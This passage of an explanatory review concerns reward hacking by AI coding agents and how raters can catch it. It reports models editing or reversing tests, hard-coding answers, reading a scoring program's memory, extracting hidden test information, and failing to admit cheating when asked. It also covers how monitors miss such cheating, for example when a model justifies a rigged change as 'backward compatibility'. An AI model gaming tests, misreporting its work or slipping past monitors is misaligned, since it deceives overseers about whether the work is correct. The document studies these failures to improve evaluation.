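Models also exploit realistic tasks, according to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*. On GSO, a benchmark where models try to make real open-source code run faster, they tampered with the test setup, fitted their code to the test inputs, and removed features to appear faster. The same paper raises the objection that impossible tasks invite cheating, because a model can't pass them any other way. Some of the responses to impossible tasks are also defensible, because a programmer who finds a wrong test might reasonably correct it, although these models were told not to.

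EvilGenie reports rates of reward hacking on problems that mostly do have honest solutions. Gabor and colleagues gave three coding agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, with most of the tests in a file that the agents could read and edit. They counted hard-coded answers and edited tests as reward hacking. They separately counted heuristic programs, which handle some inputs properly and guess the rest. One such program searched for the answer when the input was very small and otherwise printed 0, because 0 was usually right.

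| Agent and model | Hard-coded answers or edited tests, 145 sound problems | Heuristics, same problems | Hard-coded answers, 9 problems with flawed tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 4 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4 | 2.1% | 20.7% | 3 |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.7% | 0% | 2 |

Outright hacking was rare on problems with sound tests but much more common on the nine with flawed tests, some of which accepted only one of several right answers. One problem asked for any pair of numbers meeting certain conditions, but its test for an input of 1 accepted only (20250126, 1). An agent could hardly pass that test without hard-coding the pair. Faulty reference tests can therefore reward hacking as well as misgrade programs written without it.

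METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports a similar contrast between sets of tasks. The model o3 hacked 0.7% of its runs on HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, and more than 43 times as often on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. On one RE-Bench task, it eventually hacked every run. In one example, o3 had to write code for a fast calculation, and the scoring program would compare the result with a known correct answer. Its code searched the scoring program's memory for that answer and returned it.

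The model could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench, which may have given it the idea of hacking and made hacking easier. But METR notes that these tasks may also have been harder, and that it ran the model differently on them. Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it, so the large effect of prompts in ImpossibleBench may not carry over to other tasks.

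The problem has not clearly gone away in newer models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. But METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

METR could not reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability because of the cheating. METR estimates the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model completes in 50% of attempts. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

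None of these evaluations involved training the models, so they can't show that rewarding test results caused the behaviour. METR attributes it to models learning to cheat when training rewarded cheating, then doing the same on similar tasks. That is plausible, but confirming it would require comparing the same model before and after such training. Wen and colleagues made that comparison for easy tests, though their model's wrong programs were not necessarily deliberate tricks.

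### What a rater needs to know about a passing run

A report that all tests passed means little until the rater knows who wrote the tests and whether the model could see or change them.

| Who wrote the tests | What the model could do | How a wrong program might pass |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Choose and revise them | They avoid hard inputs or share the program's mistake |
| A developer or user | Read and edit them | The model weakens a test or special-cases its input |
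| A developer or user | Read them only | The model special-cases the inputs |
| A developer or user | Neither | The tests don't cover the fault |
| The rater, after the model has finished | Neither | The tests resemble easy ones that training rewarded |

The model's own tests are the weakest evidence of correctness, because a model that misreads the request may make the same mistake in both the program and the test. Raters could check each expected output against the request, but the programmers in Kaufman and Murali's study often missed such mistakes.

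Many coding agents run tests and revise their code until it passes. If an agent submits only passing programs, every wrong program that reaches the rater has also passed, as in the bottom row of the Bayes table. The testing may have improved the program, but seeing it pass the same tests again gives the rater no further reason to trust it.

If the model could edit the tests, the rater needs to know whether it did. In one ImpossibleBench task, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a test so that it required two things to be identical instead of different, and added a comment justifying the change. A rater who saw only the final result couldn't tell that this had happened. A platform can keep such edits from affecting the result by restoring the original test files before the final run, as Zhong and colleagues did in one of their experiments, but the model can still write code that special-cases the tests.

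Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The UK's AI Security Institute reports that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. Its analysis covers cybersecurity tasks, so the rates may differ for ordinary programming.

### Hidden tests and fresh tests

A model can't special-case an input it has no information about. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests, the rate at which models passed impossible tasks fell almost to zero. That was nearly guaranteed, since a model has little chance of producing the specific wrong answer a hidden test requires. Hiding the tests also made models worse at the original, solvable tasks. Giving models read-only access to the tests restored most of the lost performance and prevented them from editing the tests, but it didn't prevent the other tricks.

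EvilGenie better shows whether hidden tests catch wrong programs on ordinary tasks. Gabor and colleagues held back 30% of each problem's tests, up to ten. On the sound problems, six of Claude Code's heuristic programs passed all the visible tests, and three of these also passed the hidden ones. The hidden tests came from the same set as the visible ones, so they had the same gaps.

Hidden tests also have to be inaccessible to the code a model writes. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about a hidden test set. In another task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Someone running model-written programs would need to keep the tests and answers out of the sandbox as well as the prompt.

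Drawing new tests for every rating would stop a model from learning particular inputs. Jain describes how LiveCodeBench uses a program to generate inputs and a reference solution to supply the expected outputs, so researchers can produce as many new tests as they like. New tests would work well against the special-cased second-largest function. Of the 1,000 lists of three whole numbers between 1 and 10, the extra line corrects the answer for only one, so the program is still wrong on 134. Three new random lists would expose it 35% of the time, the same as before the model added the line.

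Fresh tests are less likely to catch a heuristic if the generator seldom produces hard inputs. If 0 is the right answer for 95% of the inputs it generates, a program that always prints 0 will pass all of ten fresh tests about 60% of the time. This method also needs a reference solution, which ordinary users don't include in their requests.

Wen and colleagues' main experiment shows that fresh tests from raters are not enough by themselves. The model never saw the raters' tests, but those tests were easy in the same way as the ones rewarded in training. Raters would do better with fresh tests that include unusual inputs, perhaps chosen by a tool. The TiCoder study found that well-chosen tests helped people pick correct programs, but the model that wrote those programs had not been trained to pass people's tests.

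### Tests written before the rater sees the program

A rater could also write the tests before opening the program. If the request is for the second-largest distinct number in a list, a rater who starts from the request is more likely to notice the word "distinct" and test repeated numbers, while one who has just read `sorted(xs)[-2]` may think mainly about sorting and test lists in different orders. Writing the tests first also stops the model's comments or examples from influencing which inputs the rater tries.

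The closest human evidence comes from Basili and Selby's experiment, where functional testers, who never saw the code, had no clear advantage over people who read it. But the programs did not come from a model trained to get past testers, and the testers could not read the code afterwards, as a rater could. In Spadini and colleagues' experiment, reviewers who read existing tests first did not find more bugs in the program. Neither experiment compared tests that the same raters wrote before and after seeing a program.

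Writing tests early doesn't make them less predictable. If raters always begin with one short list and one empty list, training can still favour programs that handle those two. If developers later use the same tests as a reward, they will be training the model directly against them. They could avoid this by keeping some tests for evaluation only and varying the kinds of inputs that raters try.

### Reading for special cases

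Code that special-cases a test's inputs may pass the test but be obvious to a rater who reads it. For example, a rater who sees a line returning 3 for exactly [5, 5, 3] can tell that something is wrong without running another test. METR considers much of the cheating it has seen easy to spot, because models often describe what they are doing and the resulting programs tend to fail in obvious ways. In other cases, the reviewer had to know the task and read the code closely to notice the cheating.

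Most measurements of this kind of reading come from models rather than people. On EvilGenie's sound problems, GPT-5 judged submissions from the request and the final code, with one false alarm and no known misses. Gabor and colleagues reviewed the flagged programs by hand but did not check every program that GPT-5 classified as legitimate, so it may have missed some. The whole comparison included only 12 confirmed cases of hacking.

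Cheating is harder to detect in longer programs. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models look for cheating in records of agents' work. The models detected 86% to 89% of it on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench, where tasks can involve several files. In one case, the task was to replace outdated names for a database setting, but the altered test required the outdated name to take priority. Claude Opus 4.1 wrote code that did this and justified it as "backward compatibility", which the monitor accepted.

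A rater could make the same mistake or the opposite one. Gabor and colleagues note that honest programs often treat certain inputs separately or store answers to run faster, so a rater who rejects every such line will wrongly reject some honest programs. Running the program on similar inputs can help the rater judge these cases. If a function has a separate line for [5, 5, 3], the rater can try [6, 6, 3] to see whether the general code works.

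Jain's results support combining the two kinds of evidence, at least for automated checkers. One checker chose among 26 proposed patches by running tests, and another scored the agents' work without running anything. The first checker's choices solved 43.7% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, the second's solved 42.8%, and the two combined solved 51.0%. No comparable experiment covered here gave human raters a passing run and asked them to look for special cases, so it is unclear how many they would find in ten minutes.

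If raters learn to spot special cases, their verdicts will become part of the training reward too. METR warns that penalising only the hacks a monitor detects can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor misses. It suggests using detected hacks to repair the scoring system instead. If a model special-cased a function for finding the second-largest number in a list, this would mean adding more lists with repeated numbers to the tests, so that the special case no longer earns a reward.
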